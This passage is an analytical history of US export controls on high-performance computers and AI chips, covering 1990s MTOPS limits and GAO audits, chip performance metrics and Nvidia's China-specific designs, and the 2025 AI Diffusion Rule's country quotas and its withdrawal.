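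In 1997 it came to light that a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems had sold a computer without a licence, and that the machine had ended up at a weapons research institute in Changsha run by the Chinese army. It went back to the United States that November, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006).

IBM's subsidiary knew enough to give a false account of its customer, so the sales were not an innocent screening mistake. The 1996 rules made such a lie more useful because, for machines within the civilian limit, a seller who claimed a civilian buyer could ship without any official reviewing the sale.

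### Compulsory notice and visits

Congress restored official review of computer exports through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. The act required companies to tell the Commerce Department before they sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and the government's arms control agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the company had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery, whether or not it had needed a licence.

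GAO's audit *Export Controls* (September 1999) examined the first results. Between February 1998 and March 1999, companies gave notice of 938 sales. Agencies let 828 go ahead, objected to 101 and returned nine as incomplete. Of the 101 contested sales, Commerce approved 16, refused six and returned 79 without a decision. Those 79 were also blocked unless the company applied again. Some exporters responded by offering the customer a computer just below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no notice.

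Nine of the contested sales were to buyers who had already received fast American computers without a licence. Commerce pointed out that these were under 3% of the earlier unlicensed sales. The auditors agreed that the number was small but took the cases as proof that officials could recognise suspect customers whom sellers had missed. They were probably right, although an agency's objection showed only that it suspected the buyer. Most of the arms control agency's objections over China concerned telecommunications companies, which it thought had close ties to the army.

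In the first year after the act, companies exported 390 computers that Commerce was supposed to inspect, but it verified only 104 of them, or 27%. China accounted for 190 of the 286 unverified computers, or nearly two-thirds. American officials had verified only one of the 191 machines sent there.

China had allowed no verification visits before June 1998, citing sovereignty, and 105 of the unverified computers arrived before then. That month the two governments agreed to visits under certain conditions, including that the Chinese authorities had issued a certificate for the buyer. Commerce did not require American exporters to obtain the certificate until February 1999, so another 82 computers had entered China without the document needed for a visit. Requests for the remaining three were pending. Commerce considered it futile to pursue the older machines. Outside China it had verified 103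 of 199 computers, so Chinese resistance explained much of the shortfall but not all of it. The backlog was about 700 visits in January 2002, though some of those computers were by then too slow to be worth controlling.

Commerce reported that all 104 completed visits were favourable. In one unfinished visit, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

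GAO reported in 1998 that even a completed visit confirmed where a computer was but not how its owner used it. Inspectors checked the serial number, looked for upgrades, asked who could access the computer remotely, and noted whether security seemed too strict for an ordinary business. Specialists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide a computer's real work and that the visiting officials were not trained to detect this. An expert could examine the data on the computer, but this was expensive and intrusive. Cold War licences had required daily logs for the most powerful computers, but by 1998 Commerce no longer reviewed such logs and left safeguards to the exporter.

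### How ordinary computers overtook the limits

The limits for tier 3 rose faster than the inspectors could work. In July 1999 the government announced limits of 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 6,500 for military buyers. In August 2000 it replaced these with a single limit of 28,000. The limit rose to 85,000 in January 2001, and a year later the Bush administration announced 190,000. The limit for military buyers had risen 95-fold in six years, although a computer of any speed could still require a licence if it was for use in weapons of mass destruction.

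Officials based these figures on what the industry was about to sell. An eight-processor computer due in early 2001 was expected to reach 26,000 MTOPS, so they set the limit at 28,000. A popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips reached 190,000, and they raised the limit to that level. In 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, several times the military limit of 1996, and many exceeded the civilian one.

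The 1998 act required the president to justify each increase in the limits, including its effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found the justifications inadequate. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report mentioned 22 and did not assess what Russia or China might gain from any of them. In a July 1999 report, the president had conceded that computers of any speed were useful for significant military work. The government raised the limits because it believed it could no longer maintain them, regardless of the computers' military uses.

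Clusters of linked ordinary computers, already a problem in CoCom's last years, weakened the controls further. By 1999 engineers had built clusters from readily available components that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit Washington set in 2000. On paper, 41 PCs with the fastest Pentium III of late 1999, rated at 1,710 MTOPS each, add up to that figure. Each PC fell below the 2,000-MTOPS threshold, so selling it required no licence, notice or visit.

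Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, told the auditors that people in China and India had the skill to build clusters. Running a cluster was harder, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. This made a cluster less useful than a finished supercomputer of the same rating, but a weapons programme with patient engineers could still use one.

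MTOPS was also a poor measure of individual machines' performance. It depended almost entirely on the processor's clock speed and left out the time spent fetching data from memory or passing it between processors. Specialists at a 1997 Defense Department meeting found that computers' real performance differed from their MTOPS ratings by up to a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow.

The auditors called the whole system ineffective in December 2000. Clinton said a month later that he favoured ending controls on fast computers, but the 1998 act prevented this. The House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the relevant parts of the act. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic, which was a better way to rate a single machine but did not stop anyone from connecting several.

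### The dispute over foreign availability

The government's case for relaxing the rules rested largely on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. The study based controllability on factors such as a machine's size, its price, the number sold, whether dealers handled it and how easily the owner could upgrade it. It argued that customers would begin replacing a model about two years after it went on sale, and the manufacturer would lose track of the old machines. Tracking them would cost more than government or industry would pay, and ineffective controls would burden American companies and discredit the system.

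GAO objected that the study offered no data to support this claim. The study had not estimated the cost of enforcement, and estimates of the number of machines at which tracking became difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with faster computers, although it had been asked to, because the government did not collect the necessary intelligence. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS if everything below 4,000 was uncontrollable.

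GAO's companion report, *Export Controls* (1998), applied the test in American export law, which is whether a buyer can get comparable goods in sufficient quantity from foreign suppliers without restriction. It found few such suppliers. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two reported no sales to tier 3, and Japan controlled its exports under its arrangement with Washington. One German company had made a few sales to tier 3. American manufacturers could not name any tier 3 sale that they had lost to a foreign rival. The report put China's home-built Galaxy and Dawning machines at about 2,500 MTOPS. China claimed 13,000 for its newest machine, but American officials could not confirm this. According to one Energy Department official, Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

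Commerce called this test a "Cold War concept". It argued that the test should be whether a determined buyer could find an American computer somewhere in an open world market. It added that many military tasks ran well enough on slow machines and that a fast computer would not by itself improve a country's arms industry. When the auditors asked for the research behind these claims, Commerce cited only the Stanford study. The Energy Department had concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a ban on testing, when simulation would have to replace explosions. Russia stood to gain less because it had so much data from past tests.

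GAO and the Stanford researchers were arguing about different kinds of supply. GAO was right that foreign manufacturers were no threat in 1998, which weakens the claim that controls were giving the market to foreign rivals. The Stanford researchers were concerned with American goods that no one could track after the sale. Their figures were guesses, but later events supported their concern, and within five years GAO itself was warning that controls on individual computers could not stop anyone from building a cluster. Neither side showed how much the faster machines helped any foreign weapons programme.

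### Intel, Tianhe-2 and the Chinese supercomputers

By 2015 China had the fastest supercomputer in the world, Tianhe-2. The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military institution, had built it in 2013 with tens of thousands of processors from the American company Intel, and planned to add more. In 2014 the US government told Intel that it would need a licence to supply them. Intel applied, and the government refused. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. According to its notice, officials believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were in use for "nuclear explosive activities". The listing allowed the government to block chip sales to these institutions without proving that each chip exceeded a speed limit.

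In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China and ran the standard supercomputer test at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion operations a second. Tianhe-2, an earlier Chinese machine, had reached 34 petaflops. Tianhe-2's builders later replaced its Intel accelerators with a Chinese design, the Matrix-2000, but kept its Intel main processors. The upgraded machine reached 61 petaflops by 2018.

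The refusal delayed the Tianhe-2 upgrade, but it is unlikely to have been the origin of its Chinese rival, TaihuLight, which appeared only sixteen months later. An earlier Sunway supercomputer had already run on Chinese processors in 2011. The refusal did give Chinese laboratories a strong reason not to depend on Intel again. TaihuLight was also a smaller advance than its headline speed suggested. In 2016 it scored lower than the Intel-based Tianhe-2 on a second test, which depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory.

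## How a chip is measured against the legal limit

Sellers classify their own goods, so if the rule only described an "advanced AI chip", each seller would decide which chips counted. The rule therefore needs a numerical limit that a seller can look up and an inspector can check. But a chip's designer can also look up the limit and design a chip to fall below it, as Nvidia did with the A800, the H800 and the H20 under successive American limits. Each chip kept most of the capabilities that the limit then in force did not measure.

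A chip's usefulness depends on its arithmetic speed, which is the obvious thing to limit, but also on its links to other chips, the number of chips the buyer can join together, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between processor and memory in gigabytes (GB) per second. If a limit covers only one of these, designers have a reason to reduce that one and keep the rest. The number of chips is the hardest to cover because it depends on the buyer's data centre rather than the product. BIS rates AI accelerators one chip at a time, although its older entry for computers adds up performance across chips. A server comes under the AI controls if even one chip inside it does.

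### Total processing performance and performance density

The formulas come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic operation in multiplying grids. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet.

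The bit length used is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Many chips perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip has a different TPP at different bit lengths, the highest is used.

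Nvidia's data sheet for the SXM version of the H100, the type used in eight-chip servers, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", meaning that half the numbers in a grid are zeros that the hardware can skip. BIS counts only dense grids, with nothing skipped, which halves the speed to about 989 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The Nvidia specifications that analysts published in late 2023 list 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second for the H20, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368.

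Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's qualifying silicon in square millimetres. The H100's main piece of silicon, or die, measures 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4. The H20 has a die of the same size with much of the arithmetic circuitry switched off, and its density is about 2.9. The area includes switched-off silicon but excludes silicon with older, flat transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching a large piece of cheap, obsolete silicon.

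The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the main products, all without sparsity.

| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillion a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other accelerators (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
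| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 900 |

### October 2022: speed together with links

The first limit, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips that scored 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP and could also exchange at least 600 GB a second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory. Nvidia's A100, its best accelerator before the H100, only just met both conditions.

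A chip was restricted only if it met both thresholds, so lowering either figure was enough to avoid the restriction. Nvidia slowed the links between chips, from 600 to 400 GB a second to turn the A100 into the A800, and from 900 to 400 to turn the H100 into the H800. It also removed nearly all of the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations need but AI training does not. Both new chips kept the full 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth of the originals.

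Slower links hurt training, but engineers can arrange the work so that less data moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, it limited how widely each piece of text travelled between servers and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to manage communication. These measures took engineering time and some computing power, but the setback was much smaller than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had intended. A year after the first limit, BIS acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

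### October 2023: TPP and density

BIS then stopped using link speed as a test. In reply to one comment, it wrote that it was keeping the measure, but the legal text in the same document has no such test, and the National Law Review also reported its removal. BIS also had reason to clarify how the score was calculated. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning, and the 2022 definition covered almost any manipulation of bits. That definition also used the longest input or output as the bit length, which, read literally, doubled the score of a chip that multiplied 16-bit numbers and produced a 32-bit result.

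The new thresholds combined TPP with performance density:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Stricter category |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Stricter category |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Lighter category |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Lighter category |

An exporter could ship a chip in the lighter category to China without a licence if it notified BIS and officials did not object within 25 days. A chip in the stricter category needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default.

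BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large controlled chip with several small ones. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, and the four together would match the H100's arithmetic speed. But each would have a quarter of the silicon, so the density would still be 19.4 and all four would be in the stricter category. The designer would have to cut the H100 into ten to get each piece under 1,600, and would then have ten times as many chips to link together.

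The A800 and H800 were now over the limit on TPP alone. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, was below every limit in the table. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 limit for a chip with that TPP. The L2, a smaller chip Nvidia prepared at the same time, had a TPP of about 1,540, just under the 1,600 floor. This time Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance to about 15% of the H100's and restored the links to 900 GB a second. It also gave the H20 more memory than the H100 (96 GB against 80 GB) and about a fifth more memory bandwidth.

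BIS treated gaming chips separately. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, and let exporters ship faster ones after giving notice. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, exceeded 4,800, and Nvidia made a version for China, the 4090 D, that was about a tenth slower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later added a note to the same entry on the control list but did not change the TPP and density thresholds.

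### Why a weak training chip can run models well

During training, a chip processes large batches of text at once. Each time it fetches part of the model from memory, it uses that part in thousands of calculations, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100.

Running a model is different because the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory, and it does only about two operations with each number it reads. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers occupies 70 GB. An H100 can read it at most 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 would be faster while using less than 3% of its arithmetic speed.

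That example favours the H20, since operators normally serve many users at once. A chip can use one reading of the model to produce a token for each of them, so each extra user adds arithmetic but no further reading of the model. On the same simplified assumptions, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. The H100 also processes long prompts faster, because a chip can process all the words of a prompt together, as in training. In practice, each user's conversation also uses memory bandwidth, which restores some of the H20's advantage.

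A limit based on arithmetic speed therefore restricted the training of AI models much more than their use. The distinction between training and use has also become less clear, because developers now train models partly by having them write many trial answers and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 is well suited to writing those answers.

### December 2024: memory

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a product in its own right. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) justified the control on the grounds that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. The limit is set on bandwidth divided by area, at 2 GB per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. Making a slower version to stay under the limit would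 have made little sense, because buyers choose HBM for its speed.

This control targeted companies in China that build their own accelerators and need to buy the memory. It did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed below the limits even though memory was its best feature. The US government closed this gap in April 2025 with a letter to Nvidia. According to the company's filing with the US securities regulator, the letter required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The letter made link speed a reason for control again, 18 months after officials had dropped it from the published entry.

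### January 2026: ceilings for possible sale

Unlike the earlier limits, the ceilings in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) determine which applications to sell chips to China officials consider case by case, instead of presuming refusal. They do not exempt any chip from the licence requirement. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second.

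BIS named two chips that fit within the limits, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, has faster memory, and is well below both ceilings. AMD's specifications give the MI325X about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of roughly 20,900, and 6,000 GB a second of memory bandwidth. BIS very likely considered that chip when it set the TPP ceiling at 21,000. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB a second, exceeds both ceilings.

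Nvidia designed the H200 for the general market and did not have to cut anything to make it fit the limit. BIS also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a chip designed later to fit the limit would not qualify. For a similar reason, the rule defines memory bandwidth broadly, including HBM, ordinary graphics memory, and any traffic to memory that the applicant does not count under the chip's links. The applicant must also report link speed, but the rule sets no ceiling on it.

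Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, a chip's rating is the highest speed its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. For sales under the 2026 policy, BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment and confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states.

### Fixed and moving limits

The 4,800 threshold has not changed since 2022, when it was just below the A100's score. The B200 scores seven and a half times the threshold, so the gap between what China may freely buy and the best American chip has widened without any new decision. A fixed limit was intended to have this effect. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, rejected the old "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead and called for "as large a lead as possible". A fixed limit is also the simplest kind for companies to plan around.

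The threshold has the same weakness that ruined the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, which is that ordinary goods can catch up with it. Within a year, the RTX 4090 had begun to do so. BIS responded by exempting consumer chips, under light supervision, instead of raising the threshold for everyone. This is easier to sustain than the 1990s system because data-centre accelerators are a distinct product from a handful of makers, but it depends on gaming cards remaining awkward to use in large clusters.

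The alternative is to raise the limit as the market advances. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 decision in a BIS press release by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". A rising limit keeps officials from wasting effort on goods that anyone can get, and it preserves sales for American firms. But a given amount of computing power does not become less useful to a foreign army as the market advances. The January 2026 ceiling was more than four times the 2022 threshold, and BIS did not publish an estimate of what the additional computing power would let Chinese buyers do.

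A government could instead set the limit as a fraction of the best chip on sale, such as half its speed. The buyer's disadvantage would then stay constant, and officials would not have to negotiate each increase. Current policy resembles this, since the H200 has about 44% of the B200's TPP and 60% of its memory bandwidth, but the ceilings are fixed numbers, so the ratio will fall with each new generation unless BIS raises them. A buyer can also make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Nine H200s have roughly the same TPP as four B200s. They need more space and electricity, but a buyer with enough money could accept that. Limiting a buyer's total computing power therefore also requires a limit on quantity, which the 2026 policy includes.

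The United States could also set the limit at the performance of China's best chips, so that it refused to sell only what Chinese companies could not make themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security came close to this approach in 2023, when it described its controls as aimed at "key gateway items" that China did not produce, and asked the public for information on Chinese capabilities. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second by analysts' figures, which gives it a TPP of roughly 12,500. By this standard the 4,800 threshold is far too low, because a buyer refused a chip at that level would mostly buy from Huawei instead. However, a speed rating does not show how many chips Huawei can make. If Chinese buyers want more accelerators than Chinese factories can supply, an imported chip no better than the local one still adds to China's total computing power.

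## Country quotas: the AI Diffusion Rule and the division of the EU

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, to try to cap the total computing power that most countries could import over three years. The 1996 tiers had limited the speed of each computer but not the number of computers. A limit on the speed of each chip likewise does not stop a buyer with enough money from ordering more chips. No government has published a fuller plan for rationing computing power by country. The rule also split the EU, with ten members in the top tier and 17 below it.

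### Three tiers and a worldwide licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) requires a licence to export chips in the stricter category of the October 2023 rule to any destination. Exceptions lift this requirement for much of the trade, depending on where the buyer is and where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

| Tier | Members | Terms for advanced accelerators |
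|---|---|---|
| Top | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No licence and no ceiling for local companies that sign a certificate |
| Middle | Everyone else, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Presumption of approval up to a national allocation, then refusal |
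| Bottom | China, Macau, Russia and the other countries in Group D:5 | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS said it had limited the top tier to countries where the government had measures against diversion and local companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. It did not explain how it had applied these tests to particular countries.

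A top-tier buyer promised in its certificate not to pass chips to companies from outside the tier, or to rent such companies enough computing power to train the largest models. BIS asked to see the certificate only when a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

Each middle-tier country was allocated 790 million TPP until the end of 2027. Officials would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached that figure and refuse them afterwards. A government could double its allocation by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips. Sellers had to attach a firm purchase order to each application, and licences generally lapsed after a year, which made it hard to reserve part of a quota without a real sale.

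BIS was less clear about how it would keep count. It defined the allocation as an installed base, so chips that failed or left the country would no longer use up quota. But it planned to measure progress towards the limit by adding up the licences it issued each calendar year, which would not show how many chips had since failed or left. Officials would have needed reports from the owners to know that, but BIS required regular chip counts, twice a year, only from companies with a special approval.

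The exemption for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence if neither the buyer nor its parent company was from the bottom tier. The buyer had to purchase directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that it was within its limit. BIS wanted notice of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

### Two kinds of approved company

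Companies that wanted more could apply for one of two approvals. A "universal validated end user" had to have its headquarters in the top tier. It could then build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, with no ceiling on its total, but with limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 25% outside the top tier;
- no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

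Companies from the middle tier could also become "national validated end users", but they needed a separate approval for each country. The limit on how much computing power they could install in each country rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

Both kinds of company had to use server rooms without windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The companies had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains and avoid all ties with the armed forces and intelligence services of bottom-tier countries. A national applicant also had to hand over a list of its customers and explain how it would show that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring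 how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), chips for approved companies did not count against a country's allocation. The national quota therefore mainly limited companies that had not accepted the conditions for approval, and BIS said it wanted the quota to push them to apply for it.

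### What Poland could have bought

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so 790 million TPP equals about 49,900 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) rounds this to 50,000 high-end chips. Every ceiling for national approved companies is an exact multiple of 15,825, so BIS seems to have set the ceilings by counting H100s.

| Allowance | TPP | H100 equivalents |
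|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country allocation with assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| National approved company, end of 2025, per country | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| National approved company, 2027, per country | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

If a Polish cloud company had bought 20,000 H100s in 2025 and a state research institute had bought 12,000 in 2026, Poland would have had 17,900 left in its national allocation. A Polish telephone company's application for another 25,000 would then have exceeded the allocation by about 7,100, and officials would have refused at least the excess.

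Newer chips would have used up the allocation faster. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so Poland could have had only about 22,000 of them. The H200 would have been the best purchase because it has faster memory than the H100 at the same TPP. Chips below the licensing threshold, such as the H20, did not count toward the quota. Like the speed limits, the quota restricted training models more than running finished ones.

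Poland could still have exceeded its share lawfully in several ways. Its government could have given assurances and gained another 49,900 H100 equivalents. The telephone company could have become a national approved company and installed up to 320,000 in 2027, more than six times the country's basic allocation. Google could have put 7% of its roughly 5 million, or 350,000, in Poland. Small orders could also have added to the total, since BIS said it would count licensed chips, which implies that exempt ones would not count against the allocation. Ten buyers using the full exemption for three years would have received a total of 51,000 H100s.

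Together these come to more than 800,000, far more than Poland was likely to want. But Washington controlled all the large routes. It decided whether Poland's assurances were good enough and which companies to approve, and it could revoke an approval later. Hosting an American cloud company was the route that required the least from the Polish authorities.

The basic allocation was also fairly generous by the standards of January 2025. Its 49,900 H100s, running in one data centre at a third of their peak speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks, which Perkins Coie describes as roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. The quota would have become restrictive because it was fixed for three years, while BIS expected the leading companies' clusters to grow several times over.

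### Ten members in the top tier

The EU's top-tier members were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Those with caps included Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, the Czech Republic and the three Baltic states. This was a demotion for some of them, as Portugal had been in the top tier for supercomputers from the start in 1996 and Poland had joined it in 1999. Both are NATO members, as are most of the other EU countries that had caps.

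The Polish government protested. On the day of the announcement, two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the restrictions on selected member states. They argued that letting the EU buy American chips without limits was in America's own interest. The Commission still held this position that May, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

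National caps also work poorly within a single market. If a dealer in Berlin had sold a server to a customer in Warsaw, the sale would have been much like one to Munich under EU law, but under American law it would have been a re-export that needed a licence or an exception. Goods cross the border between Germany and Poland without customs checks or declarations, so BIS would have had to rely on the dealer's honesty and signed certificate.

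The rule's treatment of a company depended on the location of both its headquarters and its data centre. A Polish company with a data centre in Berlin could not use the top-tier exemption because its headquarters were in Poland, although officials would have presumed approval of its licence. A German company with a data centre in Warsaw also needed a licence. The rule's preamble gave it a presumption of approval too, without mentioning the Polish quota. The quota therefore restricted Polish companies in Poland more than their German competitors there.

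The EU also buys some supercomputers jointly, for researchers across Europe, through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC owns or part-owns machines in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but its seat is in Luxembourg, a middle-tier country. The exemption depended on where the chips' owner was headquartered, so on a literal reading EuroHPC might have needed a licence for a supercomputer in Germany that a German university could have bought without one.

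The caps would have done less to limit who used the chips. A company in Warsaw could have rented thousands of H100s in Frankfurt, provided they were not enough to train a model above the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS also placed no new limits on using finished models over a network. Within the EU, the caps would probably have affected investment, by giving companies another reason to build large data centres in Germany or Spain rather than in Poland or Portugal.

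### The arguments over the quotas

BIS's best argument for the rule was that it would reduce diversion. Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary, and each time BIS extended its controls to more countries, buyers could move to others. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see who would receive large numbers of chips before they shipped. The quota limited how many chips could be diverted through any one country, and the approvals let honest companies exceed it. BIS also wanted the largest training clusters to stay in countries it trusted, so that governments would have time to study each generation of models before the means to build them spread.

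Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Anthropic urged the government to keep the rule but tighten the exemption for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit. The exemption was a weak point, since 30 front companies could together have used it to import more chips in one year than a country's quota allowed in three. Smugglers would have had to sign false certificates to use it, but they were already lying to exporters.

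Nvidia, which had the most to lose, objected on the day of the announcement. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, argued that the rule would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and would weaken America's lead without making anyone safer. The gaming complaint is weak, because BIS extended an existing exception for chips not meant for data centres to every country outside the bottom tier.

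Nvidia and AMD had a stronger argument when they warned that countries with caps might turn to China. Over three years the danger was small, because Huawei had a large home market to supply first. But governments planning national computing programmes choose suppliers and software for much longer than that, and a low place on an American list gives them good reason to have an alternative. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they could not necessarily count on American AI. Microsoft wanted to build and sell in those countries, but Smith was not simply defending its short-term interest, because the company would have been an obvious candidate for universal approval.

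The critics' objection to the country list was harder to answer. A quota based on diversion risk should be smaller where diversion is more likely, yet Portugal and Malaysia had the same basic allocation. The allocation did not vary with population either, so India would have had 49,900 H100s for 1.4 billion people and Malta the same number for about half a million. BIS could reply that the danger from a cluster depends on its size, not on the population around it. That is a reasonable defence of a limit on each cluster or company, but a much weaker one of a limit on a country's total unapproved purchases.

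### Set aside, then rescinded

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the press had expected the decision to coincide with Trump's trip to the Middle East that week. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the reasons BIS gave: unnecessary burdens on industry, harm to American innovation, and diplomatic tension with partners in the "second tier". BIS did not claim that large exports to the second tier were safe, and on the same day it issued new warnings about diversion to China.

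BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Because an announcement cannot repeal a regulation, the rule remained part of the regulations. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces American trade regulations, still carried the 25% and 7% limits when it last checked its text on 26 August 2026. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, 18 months after the announcement, in the regulation that introduced controls on remote access.

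For most of that period, a foreign buyer could reasonably assume that the quotas had been abandoned but could not know what would replace them. Under the quotas, BIS had published its figures three years ahead and planned to show on its website how much of each country's allocation remained. After May 2025, a government that wanted a large supply had to negotiate to find out how much it could get.

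### Bargaining country by country

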